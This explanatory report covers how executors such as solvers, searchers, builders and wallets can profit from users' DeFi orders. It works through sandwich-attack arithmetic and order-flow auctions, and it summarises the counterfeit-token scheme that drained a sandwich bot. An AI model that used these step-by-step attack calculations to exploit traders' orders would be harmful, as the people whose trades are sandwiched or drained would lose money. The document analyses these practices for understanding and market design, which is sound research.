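# Agents exploiting the principals whose intents they execute: evidence from decentralized finance

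## What happens when a user states a goal and someone else carries it out?

Decentralized finance (DeFi) is the trading, lending and borrowing of digital tokens through programs that run on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. No bank or broker holds the customer's money, and anyone can read the record of a completed trade. In May 2026, decentralized exchanges were handling about $45 billion a month on each of two blockchains, Ethereum and Solana, according to The Block's *Ethereum closes gap with Solana as DEX volumes converge near $45 billion* (2026).

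Decentralized finance (DeFi) removes the broker, but a user's order still passes through several businesses and automated traders before it is recorded in the ledger, and some of them can profit at the user's expense. Many users now delegate even more by signing only an *intent*, a statement of the result they will accept, which leaves the method to whoever wins the job. The *principal* is the person for whom the work is done. An *executor* is any party that carries out, routes or sequences the instruction and has some freedom over how to do so. People who give goals to AI agents and cannot watch them work are in a comparable position to these principals, but DeFi is unusual in that its executors leave a public record.

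### One swap, sent the ordinary way

Suppose a user holds 101 units of token A and wants token B. They will usually trade with an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of both tokens deposited by investors and sets the price by formula. *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes* (Yuminaga, Chen and Sui, 2025) describes a common formula, xy = k, which keeps the product of the two quantities in the pool the same before and after a trade. If the pool starts with 10,000 of each token and charges no fees, 101 A buys just under 100 B. The pool then holds more A and less B, which makes B more expensive, so the next person to trade 101 A gets only about 98 B, solely because their order came later. Transactions are added to the ledger in batches called blocks, and *maximal extractable value* (MEV) is the profit available to whoever can choose which transactions enter a block and in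 what order.

The user cannot know which transactions will execute before theirs, so the wallet attaches a limit to the order. The *slippage tolerance* is how far below the quoted amount the user will accept, and it sets the *limit price*, the worst price the order allows. With a quote of 100 and a tolerance of 2 percent, the user signs for at least 98. If the swap would return less, the exchange's program can cancel it, according to the developer documentation of Uniswap, a large decentralized exchange. The user generally still pays the network's fee for the failed attempt.

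*Becoming Immutable* (Canidio and Pahari, 2025) traces the two routes a transaction can take out of the wallet. One is the public *mempool*, a waiting area where anyone can read pending transactions. *Searchers*, traders whose programs look for profit in other people's orders, can see the size of the swap, the pool it will use and the 98-unit minimum. They cannot alter the signed transaction, but they can buy just before the user and sell just after, which pushes the user's result down towards 98 units. Traders call this a sandwich attack.

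The other route is a *private channel*, a service that sends the transaction to one or more block builders without showing it in the mempool. The wallet normally makes this choice for the user. MetaMask, a popular wallet, sends Ethereum transactions through its own private service by default, and Canidio and Pahari found that this service, unlike four competitors, did not disclose who it shared them with. A channel can see the whole order and decides who else can see it. According to *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026), users of a plain private channel on Ethereum must trust the builders, while users of a channel that auctions the right to trade around the order must trust the operator and the participating searchers.

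Channels make money in different ways. In MEV Blocker, which *Private MEV Protection RPCs* (2025) describes, builders pay a fee per block. Searchers pay for the chance to *back-run* the user, which means trading immediately after the user to profit from the price change the user caused, and the user gets a refund out of that payment. Part of the builders' fees goes to the wallets and websites that supply the orders, so a wallet's provider may have a financial reason to prefer one channel to another.

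The share of Ethereum traffic that is private depends on whether one counts transactions or the fees they pay. *SoK* (2026), a survey of MEV research, quotes an estimate of 80 percent. Pahari and Canidio (2025), in *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?*, examined 5,576 completed transactions from eight minutes of December 2024 and found that about a quarter had bypassed the mempool. But the 642 that reached just one builder paid 84 percent of the fees.

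A *builder* collects transactions from both routes, chooses which to include, and sets their order. It sees every transaction it receives and has more control over the user's place in the queue than anyone else. Users and searchers pay the builder through fees. The builder then bids to have its block added to the chain. The bid goes to a *validator*, which the network picks at random about every twelve seconds to propose the next block. Canidio and Pahari report that in more than 95 percent of cases, the validator takes a finished block from a relay, a go-between that forwards the highest-paying one. Up to 5,000 candidate blocks may compete for a single place. Three builders produced over 90 percent of Ethereum's blocks in late 2025.

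Validators rarely decide anything about a particular swap, but they still gain when someone exploits it. *From Competition to Centralization* (2024) explains that searchers tip builders for favourable placement, and builders pass part of their profits to validators in their bids.

### The same swap as an intent

In an ordinary swap, the user must choose the venue, path, slippage tolerance, fee and deadline. With an intent, the user states the result they want. *Formal Modeling and Liquidity Improvement in DeFi* (Renieri, 2026) describes this as a move from "how" to "what". A draft Ethereum standard defines the resulting order as an offer of payment for meeting a set of requirements. The firms or programs that compete to fulfill the order are called *solvers*. Uniswap's intent service, UniswapX, calls them fillers, and its competitor 1inch calls them resolvers.

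*How Intents Are Formed*, a page in the documentation of CoW Protocol, one of the larger intent systems, describes how the number the user signs is calculated. The website or wallet where the user types the order, called the *front end*, asks for a quote. The quote is the expected amount after network costs and the protocol's own fee. The front end may subtract a fee for itself. The slippage tolerance is then subtracted, and the user signs what remains. The page lists both the front end's fee and the tolerance among the settings that the front end supplies, so software that belongs to someone else may well have proposed the 98 that the user signed.

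CoW Protocol gathers signed intents into a batch, solvers propose ways to settle them, and the winners carry out their proposals on the chain. "Fast-path" orders skip the auction for speed, according to CoW Protocol's *Flow of an order*. A solver sees the whole order, including its limit. It may route the trade through pools, match the user with somebody who wants the opposite exchange, or supply the tokens from its own stock. The settlement contract, a program on the chain, checks the signature and the signed conditions, as CoW Protocol's *Intents* explains, but does not prescribe a route.

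The solver's pay comes from two places, which Zhang (2026), in *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, writes into one expression:

payoff = reward + (m − s) − c − fee

Here the reward is what the protocol pays the winner, m is the gross spread on the order, s is the improvement the solver offers the user, c is the cost of filling the order, and the fee goes to the protocol. Because s is subtracted, whatever the solver gives the user comes out of its own profit. Its only reason to offer more is the risk of losing the auction to a more generous rival.

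Intents still depend on builders and validators. The solver's settlement is a transaction that has to get into a block, so someone still decides its position there, and someone may still trade around it. According to CoW Protocol, the winning solver bears that risk because it has committed to the user's terms.

Users accepted the extra party for practical reasons. The same token trades in many pools at slightly different prices, and few people can search them all in the seconds available. Solvers can also draw on tokens that market makers hold off the chain, which an ordinary swap cannot reach. CoW Protocol says its users pay no fee for failed trades and can pay network costs in the token they are selling. It also advertises that they are never exposed to MEV bots, though they now depend on the solver instead of being exposed to anonymous searchers.

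The use of intents is easier to measure among aggregators, services that route orders across exchanges, than across the whole market. CoW DAO (2026), which governs CoW Protocol, reported that the protocol had 16.8 percent of aggregator volume in May 2026 and that 1inch's intent service, Fusion, had 14.2 percent. CoW's share of all decentralized trading was much smaller, since its $2.2 billion for that month, across every chain it serves, was less than 5 percent of the volume on Ethereum exchanges alone. Growth has been uneven. CoW DAO's *2025 in Review* (2025) reported $87 billion for the year, more than double the $40.2 billion of 2024, but the May 2026 figure was less than a third of the 2025 monthly average. Intents have also spread to transfers between blockchains. *Exploiting Liquidity Exhaustion Attacks in Intent-Based Cross-Chain Bridges* (Augusto, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026)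 counted 3.5 million such intents, worth $9.24 billion, on three services between June and November 2025.

### The two-unit gap

The user in the earlier example signed for at least 98 units when 100 were attainable. The settlement contract accepts any delivery of 98 or more, so 98.2 is as valid as 100. *Surplus* is what the user receives beyond the limit price; CoW Protocol's *Definitions* gives the same meaning. If a solver obtains 100 units, delivers 98.2 and keeps 1.8, the user's surplus is 0.2, which an interface could truthfully show as a small gain.

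A tighter limit leaves executors less to take but makes the order more likely to fail. With a limit of 99.9, they could take almost nothing, but the order would fail whenever the price slipped by more than a tenth of a percent before settlement. A limit also doesn't protect the user's gains if the price improves after signing. If 101 units become attainable, the gap above a limit of 98 grows to three, and the user could hardly have set the limit at a price that was not yet available. An order needs some gap between its limit and the market price to work, and executors can compete for that gap.

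Economists call this the *principal–agent problem*, in which one person relies on another who has different interests and better information. The relevant form here is *hidden action*, where the principal sees the result but not the choices behind it. For example, a homeowner tells an estate agent to accept anything above a certain figure. The agent follows the instruction by selling to a friend for slightly more than that, but never passes on a higher offer. The homeowner can see the sale price on the deed but has no record of the offer the agent withheld.

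### Who took the two units?

A user may receive 98 because an outsider saw the order and traded around it, because the executor kept the difference, or because an honest executor had a slow connection, chose a poor route or met a price that moved. These three cases look much alike in the user's wallet but need different remedies. Hiding an order works against outsiders, but a solver has to read the order to fill it. Confiscating a solver's deposit may deter theft but does little about bad luck.

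Bad luck explains a non-negligible part of users' losses. Canidio and Pahari obtained 15,097 candidate blocks that builders had submitted through one relay, nearly all of which lost the auction, and simulated the swaps in each. About 21 percent of user transactions appeared in some candidate block but not in the winning one, and so had to wait. For half of the swaps, the price barely depended on which block won. For 7 percent, at least a third of the simulated prices were more than one percent away from the swap's average. In the running example, that is one of the two missing units, lost or gained depending on which builder won a twelve-second auction. The sample covers only eight minutes, so the exact shares may not hold for other days, but it shows that large price differences can arise without theft.

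Real episodes do not always fit a single case. In the same data, a single losing builder held 12 user transactions for two or three rounds before they appeared in the public mempool, where a searcher sandwiched one of them. The searcher was an outsider, but someone on the private route had first delayed the order and then exposed it. Pahari and Canidio can only conjecture that a channel operator may have given the orders to one favoured builder and fallen back on the mempool when that builder kept losing. It is impossible to tell from the ledger whether this was self-dealing or clumsy engineering.

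### What the user can and cannot check

After the trade, the user can verify much of what happened. The chain records what left the wallet, what arrived, which pools the trade touched and which address settled it, so the user can confirm in about a minute that at least 98 units arrived. Tools such as the Orderflow Explorer from Allium (2025), a data company, reconstruct the recorded path of a swap from the front end through the routing services to the pools.

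The 100 is another matter. It belongs to a trade that never happened. Losing blocks are not public, and Yuminaga and colleagues describe the solver auctions they studied as running on "opaque backends". To judge executors at all, a researcher has to construct the missing trade. Yuminaga and colleagues did so by taking each solver's trade, simulating the same swap in a single Uniswap pool as it stood at the end of the previous block, and computing

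execution welfare = (solver's output − pool's output after network fees) / pool's output after network fees

For trades between ether and a dollar-pegged token in 2023 and 2024, solvers did consistently better than the older version of Uniswap, but their typical advantage over the newer version was close to zero or slightly negative. Neither comparison shows whether users got the best trade available, which might have combined several pools or used a market maker's private stock. Anyone can replay a public pool, but there is no record of whether a market maker would have sold at a given second.

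The user has one number to compare the final price with, the original quote. CoW Protocol calls the difference between them *quote deviation*. But a quote is a forecast, and on CoW it comes from solvers, who have a stake in the trade. Zhang records a rule from August 2025 under which a solver earns its quoting reward only if it later executes at least as well as it quoted. This gives a solver that quoted 100 a reason to deliver at least 100, but the quote doesn't show the user whether 101 became available in the meantime.

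## How does a sandwich attack take money from a trade?

The user's loss in a sandwich attack can be calculated exactly, because the pool's formula, xy = k, sets the price of all three trades: the attacker's purchase, the user's order and the attacker's sale.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose a pool charges no fee and holds 1,000 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, and 2,000,000 USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. Then k is 1,000 × 2,000,000, or 2 billion, and a very small trade pays 2,000 USDC per ETH.

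Suppose a user wants to spend 100,000 USDC on ETH. After the trade, the pool would hold 2,100,000 USDC, so it would have to keep 2 billion / 2,100,000 = 952.38 ETH, and the user would get the other 47.62. With a slippage tolerance of 2 percent, the order executes only if the user gets at least 46.67 ETH.

A searcher who sees the order in the mempool can work out the largest purchase that still lets it through. If that purchase raises the pool's USDC to X, the user receives

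k / X − k / (X + 100,000)

Setting this equal to 46.67 gives X ≈ 2,020,800, so the searcher spends about 20,800 USDC.

| Step | USDC in pool | ETH in pool | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000,000 | 1,000.00 | |
| Attacker buys | 2,020,800 | 989.71 | 20,800 USDC for 10.29 ETH |
| User buys | 2,120,800 | 943.04 | 100,000 USDC for 46.67 ETH |
| Attacker sells | 2,097,902 | 953.33 | 10.29 ETH for 22,898 USDC |

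The attacker makes about 2,098 USDC, and the user gets 0.95 ETH less than the quote. The attacker doesn't end up with that ETH. It is still in the pool, and the attacker has the USDC that the pool would have paid for it after an undisturbed trade. The result matches a formula that Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory*, derived for a pool without fees:

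profit = s·d·(x + d) / (x + s·d)

Here x is the pool's USDC before the attack, d is what the user spends, and s is the tolerance.

The attack stays within the user's stated terms. The user signed for at least 46.67 ETH and received 46.67 ETH, so the exchange's program did not cancel the trade. *Towards a Theory of Maximal Extractable Value I* (2022) defines an optimal sandwich as one that leaves the user exactly the minimum they agreed to accept. The attacker takes the entire difference between the quoted amount and that minimum.

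Stockbrokers can be punished for doing something similar. In 2004, US regulators fined the major market-making firms on the New York Stock Exchange more than $240 million for trading ahead of customers' orders, as Mizrach and Yoshida (2025) recount in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*. But those firms were handling the orders they traded ahead of, whereas a searcher is a stranger to the user and has promised them nothing.

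### Tolerance, pool depth and fees

The profit rises almost in proportion to the tolerance. In the example, it is about 525 USDC at 0.5 percent, 1,049 at 1 percent and 5,237 at 5 percent. If the user sets no limit (s = 1), the formula gives 100,000 USDC, which is all of the user's money, although an attacker would need unlimited funds to take all of it.

A tight limit therefore helps, but it causes more trades to fail. Heimbach and Wattenhofer looked for a tolerance that would prevent attacks without causing too many failures. A sandwich needs two extra transactions, so it is unprofitable if the most it could extract is less than two network fees. At $4 per transaction, a $1,000 trade is safe with any tolerance below 0.8 percent. They tested this on eight Uniswap pools in January 2021, when prices usually moved far less between blocks than the 0.5 percent tolerance that Uniswap suggested.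 For trades of up to $10,000, they could always find a tolerance that made an attack unprofitable without making failed trades too expensive, but for $100,000 trades they sometimes could not. Lower network fees would weaken this protection, because an attacker would need to extract less to cover them.

Pool depth matters mainly because of trading fees. Without fees, a pool ten times as deep yields nearly the same profit, but the attacker has to spend ten times as much to move the price. A 0.3 percent fee on each trade makes these larger trades expensive. The table keeps the user's order at 100,000 USDC and the tolerance at 2 percent.

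| USDC in pool | Attacker's first purchase | Profit without fees | Profit with a 0.3% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | about 21,000 | 2,098 | about 1,960 |
| 20 million | about 204,000 | 2,010 | about 790 |
| 200 million | about 2 million | 2,001 | none |

In the largest pool, no sandwich attack is profitable at any size. *The Potential of Self-Regulation for Front-Running Prevention on DEXes* (2023) proves that when a pool charges fees, a trade must exceed a minimum size to be worth attacking. With a 0.3 percent fee, that minimum is about 0.3 percent of the USDC in the pool. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) finds that returns shrink or turn negative in very liquid pools, so people who trade obscure tokens in shallow pools are the most exposed.

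The fees from the attacker's trades go to the pool's depositors, who gain a little from each sandwich. Heimbach and Wattenhofer also proved that an attacker cannot earn more than the victim loses.

### Where the idea came from

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) named this kind of profit *miner extractable value*, because miners then produced Ethereum's blocks and chose the order of transactions. Validators replaced miners in 2022, and the "m" now stands for "maximal".

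The bots that Daian and colleagues measured mostly did something simpler than sandwiching. A bot would make several trades in a single transaction and cancel them all unless it came out ahead in every token involved. In one case from November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error, and a bot bought the token elsewhere on the same exchange and sold it to them. Daian and colleagues estimated that such trades brought in at least $6 million. When several bots found the same opportunity, they kept raising the fees they offered to miners for an earlier place in the block. The paper calls these contests *priority gas auctions*, after gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computing work.

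Early sandwich attackers had to guess which fees would put their two transactions in the right places, and they could fail. Flashbots, a service that began by connecting traders with miners, removed most of that risk by letting an attacker submit a *bundle*, which contains the first purchase, the victim's order and the final sale in a fixed sequence. Searchers now send their bundles to builders.

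A user cannot avoid a sandwich attack by sending the order early. In Ethereum data from October 1, 2024, Mizrach and Yoshida found that when a transaction reached the mempool did not significantly predict its place in the block. The first leg of a sandwich was 48 percentage points more likely than an otherwise similar transaction to be in the first quarter of the block.

### How common are sandwiches?

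EigenPhi, a company that tracks MEV, counted an average of more than 4,400 sandwiches a day on Ethereum between October 2022 and September 2024, according to Mizrach and Yoshida. There were 124,946 in October 2024, or about 4,000 a day. For November and December 2024, Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, confirmed 117,581 attacks on orders from the public mempool, which is fewer than 2,000 a day. The two counts come from different data and checks, so the size of the real fall is unknown.

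In the longest series, Heimbach and colleagues found 1,786,785 public sandwiches between July 2023 and June 2026, and the daily number also fell sharply from late 2024. Attackers had fewer orders to choose from because the share of swaps that passed through the public mempool fell from 60 percent to under 20 percent over those three years. More users and wallets turned to private channels, though searchers have exploited those too.

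About 99 percent of these public attacks made money before fees, typically around $10 each. The number of attacks counted depends heavily on how one separates sandwich bots from busy traders whose purchases and sales happen to surround someone else's trade. Heimbach and colleagues counted a bot only if at least 25 percent of its swaps were part of a sandwich. A 10 percent cutoff would raise the total to 2.74 million, and a 33 percent cutoff would lower it to 760,000. Most of that drop comes from one bot that carried out 985,291 of the attacks, or 55 percent. It would fall below the 33 percent cutoff because 29 percent of its swaps were part of a sandwich.

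The best-known sandwich bot is jaredfromsubway.eth. Cointelegraph Research linked it to roughly 70 percent of Ethereum's sandwich attacks between November 2024 and October 2025, according to *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* (Torpey, 2026). The bot's victims included Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin.

In June 2026 the bot lost about $7.5 million to someone who had studied how it chose its trades. Over several weeks, the attacker set up 66 counterfeit tokens, some resembling well-known ones, with sham pools that seemed to offer easy profits. To trade there, the bot had to give the attacker's programs permission to spend its tokens. The first trades used up each permission immediately, so granting it looked harmless. Later trades left some permissions unused, and when enough had accumulated, the attacker used them to take the bot's real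 ETH and dollar tokens. Torpey, drawing on an account by the security company Blockaid, notes that the attacker does not seem to have needed a stolen key or a flaw in a contract.

### Who ends up with the money?

The searcher usually has to give most of the profit to the builder. Every searcher watching the mempool can see the same order, pool and limit, so in the example they all calculate a profit of about 2,098 USDC, but only one of them can collect it. If one offers the builder 1,000 USDC, a rival can offer 1,500 and still make a profit, and the bidding can continue until the winner would keep very little.

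Mizrach and Yoshida reconstruct a small trade from May 10, 2025, in which the user lost far more than the searcher kept. The user spent 0.83 ETH on a token called RATO and should have received about 167.1 million units. A searcher bought first with 1.59 ETH, so the user received only 157.4 million, and the searcher then sold. The user's shortfall was almost 6 percent, worth about $120. The searcher took in $128 but kept only $4.32 after costs, because nearly all the revenue went to the fee for the final sale, most of which went to the builder.

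In October 2024, the final transaction in a sandwich paid an average fee of 0.0248 ETH, about ten times as much as the other transactions in the attack. Mizrach and Yoshida put these fees at $7.89 million for the month, while EigenPhi estimated the searchers' net profit at $337,279, or $2.70 per attack. The searchers therefore paid about $23 in fees for each dollar they kept. The network destroys part of every fee, and much of the rest goes into builders' bids to validators. Fees from sandwiches funded about 9.6 percent of what builders paid validators that month.

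EigenPhi estimated that validators received 72 percent of searchers' revenue from all kinds of MEV in January and February 2023. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) cites earlier work which found that validators get most of the value when many searchers spot the same opportunity, and that searchers keep more when few do. Builders can also keep a share, since they only need to outbid other builders. One builder, Titan, produced about half of Ethereum's blocks in May 2026.

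None of this competition helps the user. However the others divide the 2,098 USDC, the user still receives 46.67 ETH.

### Trades that follow the user without hurting them

A back-run can look much like the second half of a sandwich, but the searcher doesn't buy before the user does. In the example without an attack, the user receives the full 47.62 ETH, and the pool's price rises to 2,205 USDC per ETH. If ETH still costs 2,000 USDC elsewhere, a searcher can buy 47.62 ETH there for 95,238 USDC and, after the user's trade is complete, sell it to the pool for 100,000. This is *arbitrage*, profiting from a difference in price between two markets. The searcher earns 4,762 USDC before fees, more than twice as much as from the sandwich.

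Arbitrage is also useful, because an automated market maker has no outside source for the price of ETH, and its own price stays wrong until somebody trades against it. Daian and colleagues observed that these exchanges need constant arbitrage to stay in line with the wider market. Here, the back-run returns the pool to 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC. Without it, the next buyer would pay at least 2,205 USDC for ETH that costs 2,000 elsewhere.

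MEV that doesn't harm the user can still cause trouble for the network. Daian and colleagues warned that miners might rewrite past blocks to claim the profit in them if it were large enough. This applies to revenue from arbitrage as much as from front-running. Bots that compete for the same opportunity also bid up fees.

It is also unclear who should get the 4,762 USDC. The user created this opportunity by buying everything in one pool, paying an average of 2,100 USDC per ETH when the market price was 2,000. A better route would have avoided some of that cost. After the trade, whoever trades next can take the money, so searchers will pay to go next.

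## How do order-flow auctions sell access to a user's order, and who gets paid?

An *order-flow auction* sells the position directly behind a user's transaction and returns part of the price to the user. The main ones on Ethereum are MEV Blocker, Flashbots' MEV-Share, and Blink, which merged with its rival Merkle in 2026. All three are private channels, so users take part by using a wallet that sends transactions to one of them.

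### From submission to refund

The wallet sends the signed transaction to the auction's operator. The operator gives searchers some information about it but withholds the signature, without which nobody can submit the transaction to the chain. A searcher who wants to back-run the user prepares a bundle containing a reference to the user's transaction, the searcher's own trade, and a payment to the builder that serves as the bid. Searchers cannot see each other's bids.

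The operator discards bundles that would harm the user. In the remaining bundles, it replaces the reference with the real transaction, then forwards them to builders. Under the design in Flashbots' *Announcing MEV-share beta*, a builder may include a bundle only if the builder also pays the refund. If nobody bids, the order goes to builders as an ordinary private transaction.

According to MEV Blocker's *Order flow auction*, the bundle with the highest refund wins. The builder must return 90 percent of the bid to the user and pay the other 10 percent to the validator. MEV-Share uses the same split by default. The user's share depends on the operator. BlockRazor's *BSC RPC Refund Mechanism* lists a default user share of 60 percent on another blockchain, BNB Smart Chain.

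In the earlier swap, a user spent 100,000 USDC in one pool and received 47.62 ETH. This left a back-run worth 4,762 USDC, or 2.38 ETH at the outside price of 2,000 USDC per ETH. If the winning searcher bids 2 ETH, the user gets a refund of 1.8 ETH, the builder has 0.2 ETH to pass on to the validator, and the searcher keeps 0.38 ETH before network fees.

The user now has 49.42 ETH. If the searcher had bid the full 2.38 ETH and the user had received all of it, the user would have 50 ETH, the amount 100,000 USDC buys at the outside price. At best, then, the refund makes up for the cost of sending the whole order to one pool.

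EigenPhi's *MEV-Share, Flashbots' MEV Redistribution Solution* describes a case involving the token DOBBY. A searcher paid Flashbots' builder 0.6696 ETH to place a transaction behind a trader's, and the builder sent the trader 0.6024 ETH.

### Why the highest bid cannot always win

If a searcher could also buy before the user, it could reduce the amount the user receives to the limit of 46.67 ETH and then trade the pool back to the outside price, earning 6,667 USDC instead of 4,762. The extra 1,905 USDC is the value of the 0.95 ETH that the user loses.

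This attacker could outbid every honest searcher by offering slightly more than 4,762 USDC. The user's refund would be about the same as from the highest possible honest bid, but the user would still be missing 0.95 ETH. Heimbach and colleagues explain that the auctions therefore reject front-running and sandwich bids, however high. Blink's *Bid on Transactions* describes a simple check that the user's transaction comes first in the bundle.

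That check applies only to bundles that pass through the auction. A searcher who learns enough about an order could try to trade ahead of it in a separate transaction. Heimbach and colleagues found that 62.7 percent of the private Ethereum orders targeted in attempted sandwiches appeared in at least one auction's data. The operator therefore also has to decide how much to tell searchers.

### How much should searchers see?

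A searcher who doesn't know the size or direction of a swap cannot calculate what a back-run is worth. With the full order, the searcher can calculate the 4,762 USDC profit and bid close to it, but can also plan a sandwich attack. *Selling Privacy in Blockchain Transactions* (2025) treats this trade-off as an optimization problem in which the user chooses a level of privacy to balance the auction's expected revenue against the cost of the leaked information.

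MEV-Share lets the user or wallet choose which "hints" searchers receive. By default, searchers see an identifier for the transaction and, for common exchanges, that it is a swap and which pool it uses. Flashbots' *MEV Refunds* also describes a maximum-privacy setting, which reveals only the identifier and very probably reduces the refund, and a maximum-refund setting, which reveals much more.

Searchers can recover information that the hints leave out. *Differentially Private aggregate hints in mev-share* (2025) describes brute-force search and a second method that gives complete information but costs much more in network fees. *How Informative Are MEV-Share Hints?*, a research proposal on Flashbots' forum, notes that some searchers still set their bids by rough rules.

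Flashbots' "fast" mode uses secure hardware to try to avoid the trade-off. The hardware is meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. According to Flashbots' *Settings Guide*, searchers' programs inside this hardware can read everything except the signature. The searchers themselves can read the details five minutes later, to fix faults in their programs.

MEV Blocker lets any searcher connect by default, but mixes real orders with AI-generated fakes. If a searcher buys ahead of a fake order, no victim's purchase follows to raise the price of the tokens. MEV Blocker also removes each swap's slippage tolerance, which the attacker in the earlier example used to size the first purchase. It does not show searchers orders that are unlikely to attract a back-run. Wallets can also restrict an order to a selected group of recipients.

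Blink shows approved searchers the full transaction. This lets them price a back-run precisely, but the user's protection depends mainly on which searchers Blink approves and how it polices them. *Private MEV Protection RPCs* reports that neither Blink nor Merkle disclosed its selection criteria.

*FRP-34*, a theoretical study of these auctions, finds that a searcher can still expect to profit from sandwiching a victim's order when some of its details are hidden, which is called a "blind" sandwich.

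### How much of the value do searchers bid?

*Open vs. Sealed* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.2 million transactions from Blink, Merkle and MEV Blocker between September 2024 and August 2025. On average, searchers paid out more than 95 percent of the value from sandwich attacks. They paid out smaller shares from liquidations (forced sales of a borrower's collateral) and from arbitrage that did not target a particular user's order, because fewer searchers competed for these opportunities.

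The top 1 percent of transactions produced 68 percent of the revenue, so an operator can report large total refunds even if most users get little or nothing.

The type of auction also affects the bids. When winners pay what they bid, they have a reason to bid less than the opportunity is worth. Adadurov and colleagues estimate that an open ascending auction, or one in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, would have raised auctioneers' revenue by 3.3 to 32 percent. The range is wide because the estimate depends on assumptions about how many searchers compete and how closely their valuations agree.

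Searchers also have to trust the builder, which sees the winning trade before anyone else can act on it. Ethereum has no rule to stop the builder from copying that trade. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (2026), by the same team, models a builder that can capture a fraction γ of an opportunity worth v. If the builder copies the trade, the searcher's own transaction fails and the builder loses the bid, so copying is profitable only when γv exceeds the bid. If a builder could capture 80 percent of the 4,762 USDC back-run, a searcher could make copying unprofitable by bidding 3,810. A lower bid would leave the searcher more profit but risk losing the trade to the builder.

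A builder could also leak bids. *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (2026) shows that a seller who can reveal the highest bid to other bidders earns less revenue than one who always keeps it secret. Disclosure also helps better-informed bidders, which can further concentrate the block-building market.

### A test with identical orders

For *Private MEV Protection RPCs* (2025), Vinyas and Janicot sent 273 transactions through each of four channels between December 6, 2024 and January 16, 2025. Of these, 120 were swaps, and most of the rest were simple transfers. Because they sent the same transaction through all four channels at once, they could largely see how a transaction sent through one channel would have done through another.

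| Channel | Average blocks until inclusion | Swap result compared with MEV Blocker | Average back-run value (ETH) | Average refund to user (ETH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEV Blocker | 1.34 | – | 0.00350 | 0.00350 |
| Flashbots | 1.49 | 0.21% worse | 0.00088 | 0.00088 |
| Blink | 1.56 | 0.09% worse | 0.00173 | 0 |
| Merkle | 1.86 | 0.09% worse | 0.00108 | 0 |

MEV Blocker came first on every measure, but the evidence for its lead is weak. The price differences for Blink and Merkle could easily be due to chance, and the difference for Flashbots was significant only at the 10 percent level. None of the 43 swaps between ETH and USDC produced a back-run, because that market is deep enough to absorb an ordinary trade without a profitable change in price. The refund results therefore come from a few dozen swaps of less common tokens. Blink and Merkle also required users to register for a key before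 they could receive refunds, which may explain why their refunds were zero.

Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. The text gives success rates above 90 percent for three channels and 74 percent for Merkle, but the summary table gives 84 or 85 percent for those three and 70 percent for Merkle. The table also lists Flashbots' average refund as 0.0016 ETH, almost twice the figure in the detailed results.

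Both authors worked for CoW DAO, which had launched MEV Blocker with the builder beaverbuild. CoW DAO still owned half of MEV Blocker in October 2025, according to Kowrigan's *General Authorisation & Confidence Mandate to Sell CoW DAO’s Stake* (2025).

### Wallets choose the channel and may earn money from it

Few users pick an auction themselves, because wallets such as MetaMask choose a channel by default. A wallet that makes this choice for the user is an executor, even though it never trades. According to MetaMask's *MEV protection*, network participants whom the company trusts bid to include users' orders, and the wallet sends any leftover orders directly to builders.

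Wallets can earn money from order-flow auctions. MEV Blocker passes on to wallets and websites 90 percent of the builders' fees it attributes to their orders. MEV-Share sends refunds to the user by default, but the connection settings can direct them to other addresses, so whoever writes those settings, usually the wallet, could claim a share.

Wallets can also take part of the *priority fee*, the tip that a user pays for faster inclusion. *Combined refunds*, a post on Flashbots' forum, describes how services such as Blink and Merkle began to offer this in 2024. In its example, a user tips 10 ETH through a service that reclaims 60 percent. The builder sets aside 6 ETH for the service and ranks the transaction as if the user had tipped only 4 ETH. The transaction may therefore get a worse place in the block or take longer to be included.

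Builders typically pay these rebates once a month outside the blockchain, so the user cannot find them in the public record of the trade. BuilderNet, a joint project of Flashbots and beaverbuild, has tested paying them in the same block as the trade, where anyone can see them.

The channel's owners also earn money. MEV Blocker takes no cut of the refunds, but Kowrigan reports that it earned more than 1,680 ETH in under two and a half years, which CoW DAO shared with beaverbuild. Beaverbuild therefore competed for orders as a builder while part-owning a channel that supplied them. SMG (2026), which announced in January 2026 that it had bought MEV Blocker, reports that users had received 6,177 ETH in refunds by then, or about 0.0014 ETH for each of the 4.5 million users. SMG is a division of Consensys, which makes MetaMask, so one company now owns a major wallet and a major auction.

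### Exclusive orders and the power of builders

If every builder has the same transaction, they can all raise their bids to the validator by the fee it pays, so none gains an advantage. If only one builder has it, that builder can bid more than its rivals or keep a larger profit.

Öz, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?*, examined almost 1.2 million blocks from October 2023 to March 2024. Three builders produced about 80 percent of them. Builders with more varied orders tended to win more blocks, while those with exclusive suppliers tended to make more profit. They call this a chicken-and-egg problem because builders need special orders to make money but attract them only once they win many blocks. One author worked for Flashbots, which ran a competing builder at the time.

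The market became more concentrated after that. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, report that two builders, Titan and beaverbuild, produced 87.7 percent of blocks in September 2024. They grouped two years of transactions by the contract called and looked for groups that favoured particular builders more than those builders' market shares would predict. The 75 such groups they found, out of 164,249, supplied 70.5 percent of builders' trading revenue.

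The market shares of the leading builders, Titan and beaverbuild, at first rose and fell with their revenue from exclusive orders. That link later weakened, though both remained dominant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that separating builders from validators would have concentrated the market anyway, and that exclusive orders sped this up.

A sender can give a builder exclusive access to a transaction without having a lasting deal with that builder. In the eight-minute sample described earlier, Pahari and Canidio found that senders who used only one builder supplied 7 to 8.4 percent of the value of exclusive transactions that reached the chain. Most of the value came from senders who gave different transactions to different builders.

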